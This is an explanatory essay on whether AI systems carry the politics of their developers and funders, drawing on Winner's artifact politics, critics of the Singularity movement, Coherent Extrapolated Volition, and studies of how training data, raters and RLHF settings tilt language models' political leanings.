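# Whether AI systems inherit the politics of their developers and funders

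## What does it mean to say that software has politics?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a company trains to predict text and then adapts to answer requests. People ask these models about taxes, wars and elections, and firms and public offices use them in their daily work. The developers who train the models decide how they should behave, and funders, such as investors, donors, state agencies and large customers, pay for the work. A model could therefore carry somebody's politics, either in its answers or in how it affects the standing of the people around it. Critics of the Singularity movement made this charge about future superintelligent machines. The movement consists of writers and donors who expect machines to improve themselves beyond human intelligence and try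 to hasten or steer that moment. The idea behind the charge is older, and its best-known examples are a set of road bridges and a tomato-picking machine.

### Winner's two claims

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that things, and not only people, can have politics. By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. A turnstile can be political in this sense, even though it has no opinions, because somebody chose where to put it and some people cannot get past it.

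The milder of Winner's two claims is that people can settle a dispute in their community by how they design a thing. His example was Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some of the overpasses above Moses's Long Island parkways had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner wrote that Moses ordered the low bridges to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who would have ridden to Jones Beach, his showpiece park. If so, the bridges kept his policy in effect long after he died. Winner counted this as a flexible technology because taller bridges over the same road would have had a different effect.

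Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies leave no such room, so a society that adopts them must also adopt a particular arrangement of power. His most vivid example was nuclear power. If uranium ran short, power companies could burn plutonium, a by-product of their own reactors, and terrorists or criminals might steal it. The state would then have a permanent reason to vet workers, tap telephones and plant informers, and a reason to do much more after a theft. Russell Ayres, whose legal study Winner quotes, expected pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. These effects wouldn't depend on reactor designers wanting them, and Winner doubted that a better reactor would prevent them.

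He used "require" to mean only practical necessity, and he allowed for a weaker version in which a technology merely fits one arrangement much better than others. Advocates of solar energy, for instance, held that solar panels suit local control, without claiming that they require democracy. Context also matters. A ship may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea, but only a caretaker when it is tied up at the dock.

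If an AI model's politics come from flexible design choices, another developer could build a model with different politics, but if they come from the kind of technology AI is, changing the developer would make little difference.

### How well the bridge story stands up

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced the story of the bridges to two interviews in Caro's book, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Koppelman measured eleven feet of clearance at the kerb of one bridge with a yardstick and inferred the rest of the story, including Moses's motive. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He also thought that Moses could hardly have let buses onto the parkways, whatever the height of the bridges, because park authorities across the United States barred buses and lorries from such roads. The only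 exception he found was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. The parkways were also never the only way to the beaches, since a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads already crossed Long Island.

Buses did run to Jones Beach. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a timetable in the same journal in 1999. A contributor to SIGCIS, a mailing list for historians of computing, recalls that they had thought of publishing the timetable alone as the shortest refutation ever. The conservative Manhattan Institute cites a 1937 schedule with several buses a day from Flushing to the beach.

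Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, then measured the bridges. He had always had doubts about the story, according to Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. He compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three other New York parkways of the same years. Clearances averaged 2.73 metres eastbound on the Moses road, against 3.08 on the Hutchinson River Parkway and 3.13 on the Saw Mill, according to the extract in The Daily Parker's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017). Campanella concluded that Shapiro had told the truth. He later told Jacobson (2021), in *Pete Buttigieg is right*, that the look of the bridges may have played a part but that their unusually low height made the charge of racism credible.

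His figures show that Moses built low. They are weaker evidence about buses, because a twelve-foot bus is 3.66 metres tall and, at those average heights, would also have hit the bridges on the Hutchinson and the Saw Mill. The averages do not settle this, though, because an arch gives more room in the middle of the road. The evidence for Moses's motive is still largely one engineer's memory, but the bridges undoubtedly obstruct buses. In *Path Dependence*, Ein Habar (2023) begins with a bus full of students that drove into a low overpass on the Southern State in 2018, and treats the bridge as a physical means of enforcing the legal ban on commercial vehicles.

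Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses example. Researchers at the University of California began developing the mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, and only very large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose. By the late 1970s, about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the case, explicitly said that the inventors had no wish to concentrate the industry.

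Joerges would not concede even this much. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to Woolgar and Cooper, he wrote that disproving the bridge story had never been his main point, and that he doubted Winner's claim for any technical object. He thought power lies in recognised rights over a thing, in who may use it and who speaks for it, and very seldom in its shape. That fits the parkways rather well, since the exclusion came from a traffic rule that the bridges reinforced. It fits the harvester less well, because no rule kept small growers from buying one. Joerges could rightly answer that credit and land ownership are social arrangements too, but the machine still changed how those arrangements affected people. So a modest version of Winner's milder claim survives, which is that a design, given the rules and markets around it, alters who can do what, and can do so even if nobody intended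 it.

### The neutral-tool view

The opposing view is that tools are neutral and only their use is good, bad or political. Heyndels (2023) notes that philosophers seldom defend this view explicitly, with the clear exception of Pitt (2014) in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. The view has an obvious appeal outside philosophy. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that it seems to clear inventors of blame for what their inventions do.

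The paper *All Technology is Value-neutral* argues that people act to move the world from its present state to one they value more, and that a technology adds or removes possible moves. A new bridge, for example, makes it possible to cross a river. In this view, the crossing has no value in itself, and only the people who make it reveal their values.

Software for machine tools is a fair test because two designs did the same job. In an automated workshop, a program steers the cutting tool. In record/playback, a skilled machinist cuts the first part by hand while the machine records the movements, and the machine then repeats them. In numerical control, a programmer, usually in an office, works out the movements from a drawing and sends the program to the shop floor. The historian David Noble, whom Winner cites, found that the two systems had much the same electronics and mechanics, but that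 the choice between them had crucial consequences for the struggle between managers and workers. Numerical control lets a firm make programs without the machinist's skill, which record/playback requires, so the machinist has less to bargain with.

A defender of neutrality can reply that managers did this, and that another owner could have taught the machinists to write the programs. That is true, and it counts against the claim that the software fixed the outcome. But one design lets the machinist write the program and the other lets the office write it, and Winner used "politics" to mean who can do what. The two sides disagree partly because they use the word differently. The neutral-tool view is right to reject the idea that a program has values as a person does, but it is wrong if it means that nothing political happens until somebody decides how to use the program.

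The view is harder to maintain for language models. A machine tool repeats movements that a person planned, whereas a model composes answers to questions its developer never saw. IEET makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person pulling the trigger. To assign responsibility for a model's answers, one has to know where people's choices shaped them.

### How developers make a language model

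Developers start with pretraining, for which they gather an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the network's numbers so that this word would have scored slightly higher. It repeats this an immense number of times. Nobody has to write an opinion into the network at this stage, but people do choose which texts to include, and a network that predicts editorials, forum quarrels and party manifestos well has learned a good deal about how people argue.

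Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, as if completing an exam paper. It can continue both socialist and libertarian pamphlets in different voices, so it is hard to say what political leaning the model itself has.

Post-training turns a pretrained network into an assistant. Staff or contractors write good answers for the network to imitate, and raters pick the better of two answers. The developer may also write down principles and have another model judge answers by them. Further training then makes the network more likely to give the preferred sort of answer. Suppose someone writes a guideline telling raters to favour answers that give both sides on abortion. That person has made a political choice, though they may have thought of it as good manners.

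The system prompt comes last. It consists of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, often hidden from the user. It does not change the network's numbers. A developer can rewrite it in minutes, and the next conversation will use the new version.

### A balanced model can still concentrate power

"Politics" has two easily confused meanings when applied to a model. A model's political leaning is a consistent tilt in its answers towards one side of a contested public question. The politics of a system, in Winner's sense, is how its design affects who holds power, authority or advantage.

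If a country's tax office, courts, schools and most of its newspapers all rented the same model from one company, that company would have power over them even if testers put several hundred contested questions to the model and found no political tilt. It would set the price and could turn a customer away. It could change how the model treats every citizen by editing a page of instructions and, unless the contracts forbade it, could see what officials ask. The tax office could not easily stop using the model once it had let its clerks go. Testing the model's answers would reveal none of this. A model can also have a very strong leaning and almost no effect on power, for example if a student trains a small one to recite one party's programme and shows it to three friends.

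### What would count as inheritance

A political trait can pass from makers to a model in two ways, and a model can also shift power without any such trait.

In deliberate transfer, a developer or funder intends a political trait and the system shows it. Winner's essay has a better-attested case than the bridges. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper works in Chicago. Run by unskilled men, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the firm dropped them after three years. By then they had broken the moulders' union, whose organisers McCormick had wanted to "weed out". His stated purpose is on record, and the ordinary business motive is missing. He was the customer, and Winner does not credit him with designing anything. For a language model, comparable evidence would begin with a document, such as a system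 prompt, a guideline for raters or a funding contract. Because a document alone proves only that somebody tried, the evidence would also have to show a political tilt in the answers that appears when the developer adds the instruction and disappears when the developer removes it.

Transfer is unintended when a trait enters through the choices of makers who did not mean to introduce it. For decades, American architects and engineers shut disabled people out of buses, buildings and pavements, mostly through neglect, until a movement in the 1970s forced the problem into public view. A team that picks its training texts because they are free and tidy, or hires all its raters in one city, could likewise tilt a model without meaning to. Researchers can look for this by comparing versions of a model that differ in only one step, such as the same network before and after a round of post-training,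 or two networks trained with different raters. It is harder to show that nobody intended the tilt, because the lack of a written record of intent proves little. Outsiders will often be able to show that a developer's choice caused a tilt, but not whether the developer wanted it.

The tomato harvester illustrates a structural effect, where a system shifts power because of what it does or who owns it, regardless of the opinions it states. Evidence of such an effect comes from counts of firms, jobs and contracts before and after adoption, preferably compared with places that did not adopt the system, because growers may go out of business for other reasons. Asking a model about its views does not show whether it has such an effect.

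A political resemblance between a model and its makers is much weaker evidence than it seems that the makers caused it. Bruno Latour (2022) warns that one can rarely infer a designer's intention from a design. Parisian architects of Haussmann's time put in back stairs to keep servants away from the bourgeois families they served, and did not foresee that students would later use them. If most of a developer's staff vote for one party and its model tilts the same way, the staff may have caused the tilt. The model may equally have picked it up in pretraining from text that every developer uses, and the staff may have formed their views from the same newspapers and university reading lists. If a rival with quite different employees trains on much the same text and gets the same tilt, the employees are a poor explanation. A developer may also be responsible for a tilt its staff do not share,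 since a careless choice of raters can produce a model whose answers embarrass everyone who works there.

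## What did critics of the Singularity movement object to?

The idea of a Singularity started from an argument made in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did such work better than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

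Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "Singularity". In 1993 he predicted superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years, and argued that people living before it could foresee very little of what would follow. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software, was much surer of the timetable. He plotted how much computation a dollar had bought over the twentieth century and extended the curve. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) expected that by 2020 a thousand dollars would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain. He expected the software by about 2030 and the Singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. He also looked forward to it, and The Fortnightly Review quotes him as promising that people will be able to live as long as they want.

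Believers in the Singularity never agreed on exactly what would happen. *Singularity Schtick*, a sceptic's blog post for Scientific American, lists versions in which people improve their genes, become part machine, give way to robots or move their minds into computers.

### Two organisations with similar names

Much of the criticism concerns money, and critics often linked it to the wrong organisation. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, in rented buildings at NASA's Ames research centre in California. Google co-founder Larry Page helped set it up, and Google gave it money. It ran short courses on fast-improving technologies, mostly for executives and entrepreneurs, and despite its name it was never an accredited university. NASA was mainly its landlord and host, which did not amount to endorsing Kurzweil's forecast.

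The Singularity Institute was a small research charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded in 2000. Peter Thiel, who made his first fortune at PayPal, became one of its largest donors. Its staff came to think that a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals could be a catastrophe, and that somebody had to work out good goals before one was built. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

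The two circles did overlap. Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, in 2006. But the mathematician Cathy O'Neil treated the Singularity Institute and Singularity University as one organisation. In *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), a post on her blog mathbabe, she took a 2010 New York Times article to be about the opening of the Institute, and concluded that Google's founders had a serious relationship with it. The New Atlantis describes that article as a narrow piece about Kurzweil and Singularity University. The link O'Neil does document between Google and the Institute is thin. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke at the Summit in October 2012.

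*Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) similarly grouped Kurzweil, Thiel and Google co-founder Sergey Brin as people seeking the same escape from death. Grouping them this way obscures the nearly opposite advice that the Singularity Institute and Singularity University gave. Kurzweil's followers could prepare for abundance, while the Institute's donors were funding efforts to prevent a disaster.

### Wealth, faith and corporate power

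The first of these critics, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, was an insider. He gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of beliefs he met among his colleagues: that people are only patterns of information, that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, that faster chips will bring better software, and that computers would soon overwhelm human life. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) doubted the last of these. He expected software to stay bad, which would keep the most ambitious medical technologies expensive, and he feared that a few very rich people might buy something close to immortality while everybody else went on dying. Andrew Orlowski, a British technology journalist, expressed the same worry more rudely in the New York Times in 2010, comparing the Singularity to rich people building a lifeboat and leaving the ship.

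Kurzweil replied to Lanier that prices fall. In 1985 a speech-recognition program that recognized 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 one that recognized 100,000 cost $50. He thought all these technologies would soon be almost free. This is a decent reply about who gets to use a technology, and Orlowski offered no comparable evidence that the benefits would stay with the rich. But it doesn't address who decides what the technology does. Users of a free search engine, for example, have no say in how it ranks pages.

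Lanier also feared that the creed would end up "essentially built into the software that runs our society and our lives". As an example of how people already change their behavior to suit software, he wrote that Americans borrowed money they didn't need because credit-scoring programs responded well to that kind of record. In a New York Times article of August 2010, excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity*, he called the creed a new religion and named Singularity University as one of the places that preached it. He also recommended thinking of computers as passive tools. This resembles the neutral-tool view, but Lanier concluded that if a machine has no will of its own, some person must answer for whatever it does.

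In 2017 the German writer Jürgen Geuter, who publishes as tante, took up the religious comparison in *Artificial Saviors*, an essay on the "Church of AI" for boundary 2. He granted that a new religion among engineers would do little harm by itself, but he objected to believers presenting it as science. Schools teach children to be wary of opinion and to trust experts, so people are less cautious about a creed that engineers present as a finding than they would be about a sermon. He said explicitly that he saw no conspiracy or evil plan in this. In his account, society was desperate for answers and technologists were eager to supply them.

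O'Neil was concerned mainly with where believers in the Singularity worked. Google had just hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering, and she asked what happens when these believers also control a powerful company. She thought her question didn't depend on whether the Singularity would ever happen. Davis made the most sweeping objection, that the pursuit of human-level AI helps to make the business corporation sovereign, with the last word over how people live and no democratic government above it.

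*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a paper by economists, computer scientists and political theorists, criticised OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory rather than the Singularity movement, though it objected to the word "singularity" too. It argued that a laboratory trying to build one machine that outperforms people at everything will naturally put a great deal of money under the control of very few people. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, and the paper estimated that this was roughly as much investment per employee as the Soviet planning agency directed in 1975. The comparison is striking but a bit unfair, since the Soviet planners were directing a whole economy rather than one company's research.

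### The shared argument, step by step

None of these critics sets out the whole case that a machine carries its makers' politics, but they supply the parts. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. People write the code of an AI system and set its objectives.
2. Any objective ranks some people's interests above other people's.
3. Calling the outcome inevitable or objective hides that ranking.
4. So the people who build the system, and those who pay for it, gain power that nobody can hold them to account for.

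The first step is almost obviously true of ordinary software. It has to be stated more loosely for systems that learn from examples because, as Kurzweil noted, such methods can behave in ways their designer did not predict, though somebody still picks the examples and decides what counts as success. The word "people" is a bigger difficulty. A company's engineers, managers and investors may disagree about politics, so the step shows that a system reflects somebody's choices, but not that it reflects one person's political programme.

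The critic tante held that an "objective" optimisation of society is impossible by definition. A machine might estimate that one patient has a 33% chance of surviving a heart transplant and another has a 45% chance. If the rule is to maximise survival, the second patient should get the heart. If the rule counts time on the waiting list, or the years of life at stake, the first patient may have the stronger claim. Calculation can't settle the choice between these rules, because each rule defines what the calculation is for.

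This step in the argument is weaker for other kinds of software. Kurzweil mentions programs that land aircraft, and everyone on board wants much the same thing from them. Even these programs could rank some people's interests above others', perhaps through whose houses lie under the flight path, but this would matter little. Objectives become political mainly when a system shares out something scarce. The believers tante describes would let a machine distribute a society's wealth, which is therefore about the least neutral task they could give it.

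However, a ranking need not favour the person who chose it, and the critics tend to assume too quickly that it does. The critic tante wrote that AI systems automate the biases and values of the organisations that build and deploy them. One of his examples is Google's photo service, which in 2015 labelled black people as gorillas. Google plainly didn't want that, and it responded by stopping the software from using the label. The episode suggests that the company had tested too little on dark-skinned faces. That failure harmed people and reflects whom the engineers had in mind, but at most they passed on a bias unintentionally, and the label hardly expressed a belief held by the company.

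Siddarth and colleagues have the same problem. They warn that the narrow values of a small, homogeneous group of designers become fixed in the systems, but they also write that engineers who aim at neutral fairness end up copying the biases of the society that produced their data. Both can happen, but in the second case the system reflects other people's values instead of the designer's. They also point out that social networks optimize for clicks, which are easy to count but a poor measure of customer satisfaction. So the software's objective may not even serve the owners who paid for it.

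Whether the third step holds depends on whom one is criticising, and against Kurzweil it has some force. tante quotes him comparing ethical debates to stones in a stream that the water runs around, and a reader could easily conclude that there was nothing to decide. But in his answer to Lanier, Kurzweil wrote that no particular story of the century was inevitable, only that technology would keep accelerating. He called technology a double-edged sword and expected profound new dangers. He seems to have settled on the view that nobody can stop the growth but that its uses remain open. That view still obscures the decision whether to build a given system at all.

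This step in the argument mostly fails when applied to the Singularity Institute. A commenter called Patrick, who knew some of the people involved, wrote on O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, that Kurzweil, Vinge and the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, would each refuse to endorse the others' statements in her post. By his account, Kurzweil thought the Singularity inevitable and benign, Vinge thought it probable but too unpredictable to be worth trying to steer, and Muehlhauser thought it probable and possibly disastrous, depending on the goals of the first superintelligent mind. Patrick overstated Kurzweil's optimism, but he was right that the three differed, which weakens part of O'Neil's case. She had also quoted Vinge on treating the "stay-behinds" kindly, perhaps by letting them seem to be the masters of godlike slaves, and had asked whether this was the plan for everybody else. But Vinge's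 passage opens with "suppose we could tailor the Singularity", so he was only imagining what one might ask for.

The Institute agreed with its critics that whoever sets the objective decides whose interests count, and it said so to raise money. A fair criticism is that a few people had appointed themselves to set the objective, and O'Neil's remark about "creepy elitism" comes close to saying this. She was responding to Muehlhauser's advice that one can do more good as a banker who donates than as a charity worker or a researcher. Davis adds that optimists and pessimists alike tend to treat human-level AI as inevitable. This applies at least partly to the Institute too, because calling it "probable" can discourage people from asking whether to build it almost as much as calling it "inevitable" can.

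The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. A water company's tariff also ranks interests, and few customers understand the formula, but a regulator can change it. To show that AI developers escape control, one has to look at laws, competitors and contracts. O'Neil's commenters pressed her on this point. One pointed out that Kurzweil was *a* director of engineering, below many vice-presidents and among more than 10,000 other engineers. Another noted that devout Christians already run large companies, and asked her to replace "Singularity" with "Rapture" and say what the consequences had been.

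Davis's evidence for corporate sovereignty is schemes for escaping governments. He cites Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any state's waters, Page's interest in privately owned cities, and some Google barges that he thought could stay at sea for years. Google said the barges were to be floating exhibition spaces, and soon abandoned them. Schemes like these show what some rich men would like, which is very weak evidence of how much power they have.

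Siddarth and colleagues have the better case. They argue that a company which gathers capital, computing power and data can set terms for people who depend on its systems, and that its promises to share the proceeds later are not credible while it does nothing to share control now. This effect is structural and doesn't depend on anyone's belief in the Singularity, since a firm run by complete sceptics would gain the same advantage from the same contracts.

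The argument has another gap if it is meant to cover a superintelligent machine. Lanier held people responsible because he thought they would remain in control in every likely scenario, but a machine that redesigns itself might not keep its original objectives. David Flint raised this problem in a comment on O'Neil's post. He expected Google to try to shape the Singularity in its own interest, and to fail if what follows really is unintelligible to those who live before it.

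### Why motives do not settle the forecast

Some critics write as though exposing the believers' wishes also refutes their prediction. Davis traces the work on human-level AI to a desire for immortality, and compares its forecasters to Harold Camping, the American preacher who predicted the world would end in May 2011 and then changed the date to October. The comparison has some merit, because forecasters since the 1940s have kept promising human-level machines within about two decades. But a person who badly wants something to happen can still be right that it will. Patrick made this point with an example from mathematics. If cranks send him proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, he learns nothing about whether the hypothesis is true.

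Lanier did address the forecast, arguing that software does not improve the way hardware does. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files, but his new, far faster machine had to run all night because there was so much more to index. In *Postscript Re* (Lanier 2000), a follow-up about Kurzweil, he also asked whether the exponential curves came from an arbitrary choice of milestones.

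Kurzweil replied that adding more points made the trend clearer. He conceded that software lagged, and estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. He accused Lanier of an engineer's pessimism and compared him to biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year on a ten-thousandth of the human genome and couldn't believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years. This was a disagreement about facts, and either man could have been wrong regardless of what he hoped for.

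The science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit in 2008 and treated the idea as a joke. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, writes that he now takes it seriously because ChatGPT surprised him and because some of the world's richest men had adopted versions of the idea while growing close to President Trump. He still thinks the forecast is fantasy, but he is alarmed by what powerful people do because they believe it or because it suits them to say they do. Grba (2026) likewise writes that speculation about superintelligence and the Singularity drives practice in the AI industry and fuels corporate rhetoric. Such speculation could have both effects even if no one ever builds a superintelligent machine.

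### Could a machine work out everybody's values instead?

Before most of these critics wrote, the Singularity Institute had published an answer to the charge that programmers would impose their own values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky argued that programmers should build a machine whose first task is to find out what humankind would want, rather than try to write down the right values themselves.

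Yudkowsky explained "extrapolated volition" with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in box A will choose box A, but in another sense that person wants box B. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting "volition", and added "extrapolated" because the machine has to predict it. For humanity as a whole, the machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those predicted wishes cohered and refrain where they conflicted. He also wanted objections to weigh more than approval, so the machine would need wide agreement to act and much less agreement to refrain.

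His reasons were partly political. He did not want a handful of programmers to hijack the future of the species, or people to have a motive to fight over who wrote the first program. If every competent team that followed the procedure got the same answer, it would matter much less which team finished first. This is a serious reply to the first two steps of the critics' argument, because the programmers could not simply write their views on taxation or abortion into the machine.

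Programmers would still have to choose the procedure, and that choice also puts some people's interests above others'. Suppose a tenth of a country's people own all the land and would want to keep it even with perfect knowledge. If the machine acts only when 95% of people agree, the landowners keep the land, but if 60% is enough, the tenants get it. A programmer who picks either number has decided who gets the land, perhaps without ever thinking about land. Yudkowsky prefers holding back when people object out of caution, but this favours whoever benefits from present arrangements.

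The programmers must also decide whose wishes to count, and whether to include those of animals and people not yet born. Even the phrase about having grown up further together implies a view of the good life. A member of a religious community that intends to stay apart from outsiders might well reject the exercise before it began.

The machine's operators could also tell a person who disliked the result that she would approve if she knew more, and she couldn't check. This is the critics' third step in a purer form than anything in Kurzweil, because it presents a contestable decision as a discovery about her own wishes. By contrast, people who live under constitutions they didn't write can usually read and amend them, and sometimes they voted on them.

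Yudkowsky saw the need for some check. He considered adding a "last judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop it but not rewrite it, though somebody would have to appoint the judge.

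## How do a developer's choices become a model's leanings?

A language model's political leanings come from many separate decisions about which text to use, whom to hire as raters and how intensively to train, not from engineers entering opinions directly. People make most of these decisions for reasons unrelated to politics. The first step in the critics' argument, that people set a system's objectives, therefore has to be checked at each stage of training. It also matters who makes the decision at each stage and whether anyone outside the company can see it.

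### Choosing the text

A developer's data team picks the text collections for pretraining and sets the filters that remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Companies that sell access to their models seldom publish these collections, but a few developers of open models do. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about a million documents from four public collections and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% were classified as left- or right-leaning. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The true gap may be wider, because in tests the two models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

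The collections came from three developers who had filtered them differently, but all tilted the same way across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. A team that swaps one large crawl of the English-language web for another will probably get much the same politics. This tilt looks mostly unintended, and because it is common to the whole field, it can't explain why one company's model differs from another's. A developer could still filter on purpose, for example by dropping every newspaper that supports one party, and outsiders would have no list of sources to check. Other parties can also get their text into a collection, as Chinese state media have done.

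### Writing the example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learns to imitate answers that the developer's post-training team has chosen. Outsiders can inspect these answers only if the team publishes them or uses a public dataset.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of training data matters. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular public datasets. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca contains exercises written by a model, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. After training on WildChat, the smallest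 Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, a shift that occurred within about the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, neutral answers rose by one point and supportive ones by 15.

Developers use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions. So two teams with the same base model and the same aims can produce models with different leanings because they trained on different datasets. The neutral answers in WildChat probably reflect how cautiously OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5. If so, a developer can carry another company's choices into its own model without knowing it.

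Copied answers can pass on a leaning even when they aren't about politics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave "teacher" models opposite leanings on questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion. The teachers then answered 5,000 pronoun puzzles, 5,000 exam questions and 5,000 school mathematics problems. Smaller "student" models trained on those answers leaned the same way as their teachers in every combination the researchers tried. A reader could therefore search all of a developer's published mathematics exercises and find no political content, even if training on them had changed a model's leanings.

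### Instructing and choosing the raters

Developers train models on raters' comparisons of pairs of answers, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer's staff write the guidelines for these raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the raters as paid annotators in managed systems, often crowdworkers or contractors. The public rarely sees the guidelines, and hardly ever learns who the raters are or how a contractor recruited them.

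*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that selecting raters, instructing them and combining their judgments are moral and political decisions as well as technical ones. It gives the example of a developer that treats raters as legitimate stakeholders but removes those who disagree with one another or with the designers. If the raters were meant to represent the public, their disagreement was information the developer needed.

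Even routine quality control can change what a model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A manager who decides how much inconsistency to tolerate is also deciding which answers the model will learn to avoid, probably without realizing it.

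*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also raises the possibility that raters choose the answers they believe their employer expects. This would be hard to class as either deliberate or unintended transfer, because the company's reputation would shape the ratings without anyone there asking for it. The guidelines would not reveal this influence.

### How a 60% majority can become a 98% habit

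The developer next uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. These two steps can exaggerate a small majority among the raters, as an idealised example shows.

Suppose a user asks about the minimum wage. Framing A opens with workers' pay and framing B with the costs to small firms, and the two answers are otherwise equally good. Of the raters, 60% prefer A. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

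P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For this probability to be 0.6, the difference r_A − r_B has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

The developer doesn't let the model chase high scores without limit, because it might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Training therefore includes a penalty for departing from the model it started with, and a number called β sets the weight of that penalty. Let q be the probability of framing A before this training and p the probability afterwards. The training looks for the p that maximises

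p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − β·[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first two terms are the average score. The part in square brackets, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from q. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (r_A − r_B)/β

So training multiplies the odds of framing A by exp(0.405/β). The table shows the result for models that used framing A 50% and 20% of the time before training.

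| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 94% |

With β at 1 and even starting odds, the model reproduces the raters' split. Any smaller β exaggerates the split. At 0.1, the model almost never uses a framing that 40% of raters preferred, and it uses one that 51% preferred 60% of the time. An engineer may well choose β based on how well the model does at coding or mathematics, and has no reason to think about the minimum wage. Outsiders can rarely find out which value a company used.

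### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that the raters judge only the framing, that their 60% is a real preference, and that the reward model reproduces it exactly. It also assumes that the model has only two possible answers and that training continues until it reaches the best possible p. Real training departs from all of these assumptions, sometimes by a lot.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it can inherit that model's biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical comparisons. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed during training, but closing most of it took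 roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. These are not left-right differences, but they show that reward models trained on the same raters' judgments can give different scores.

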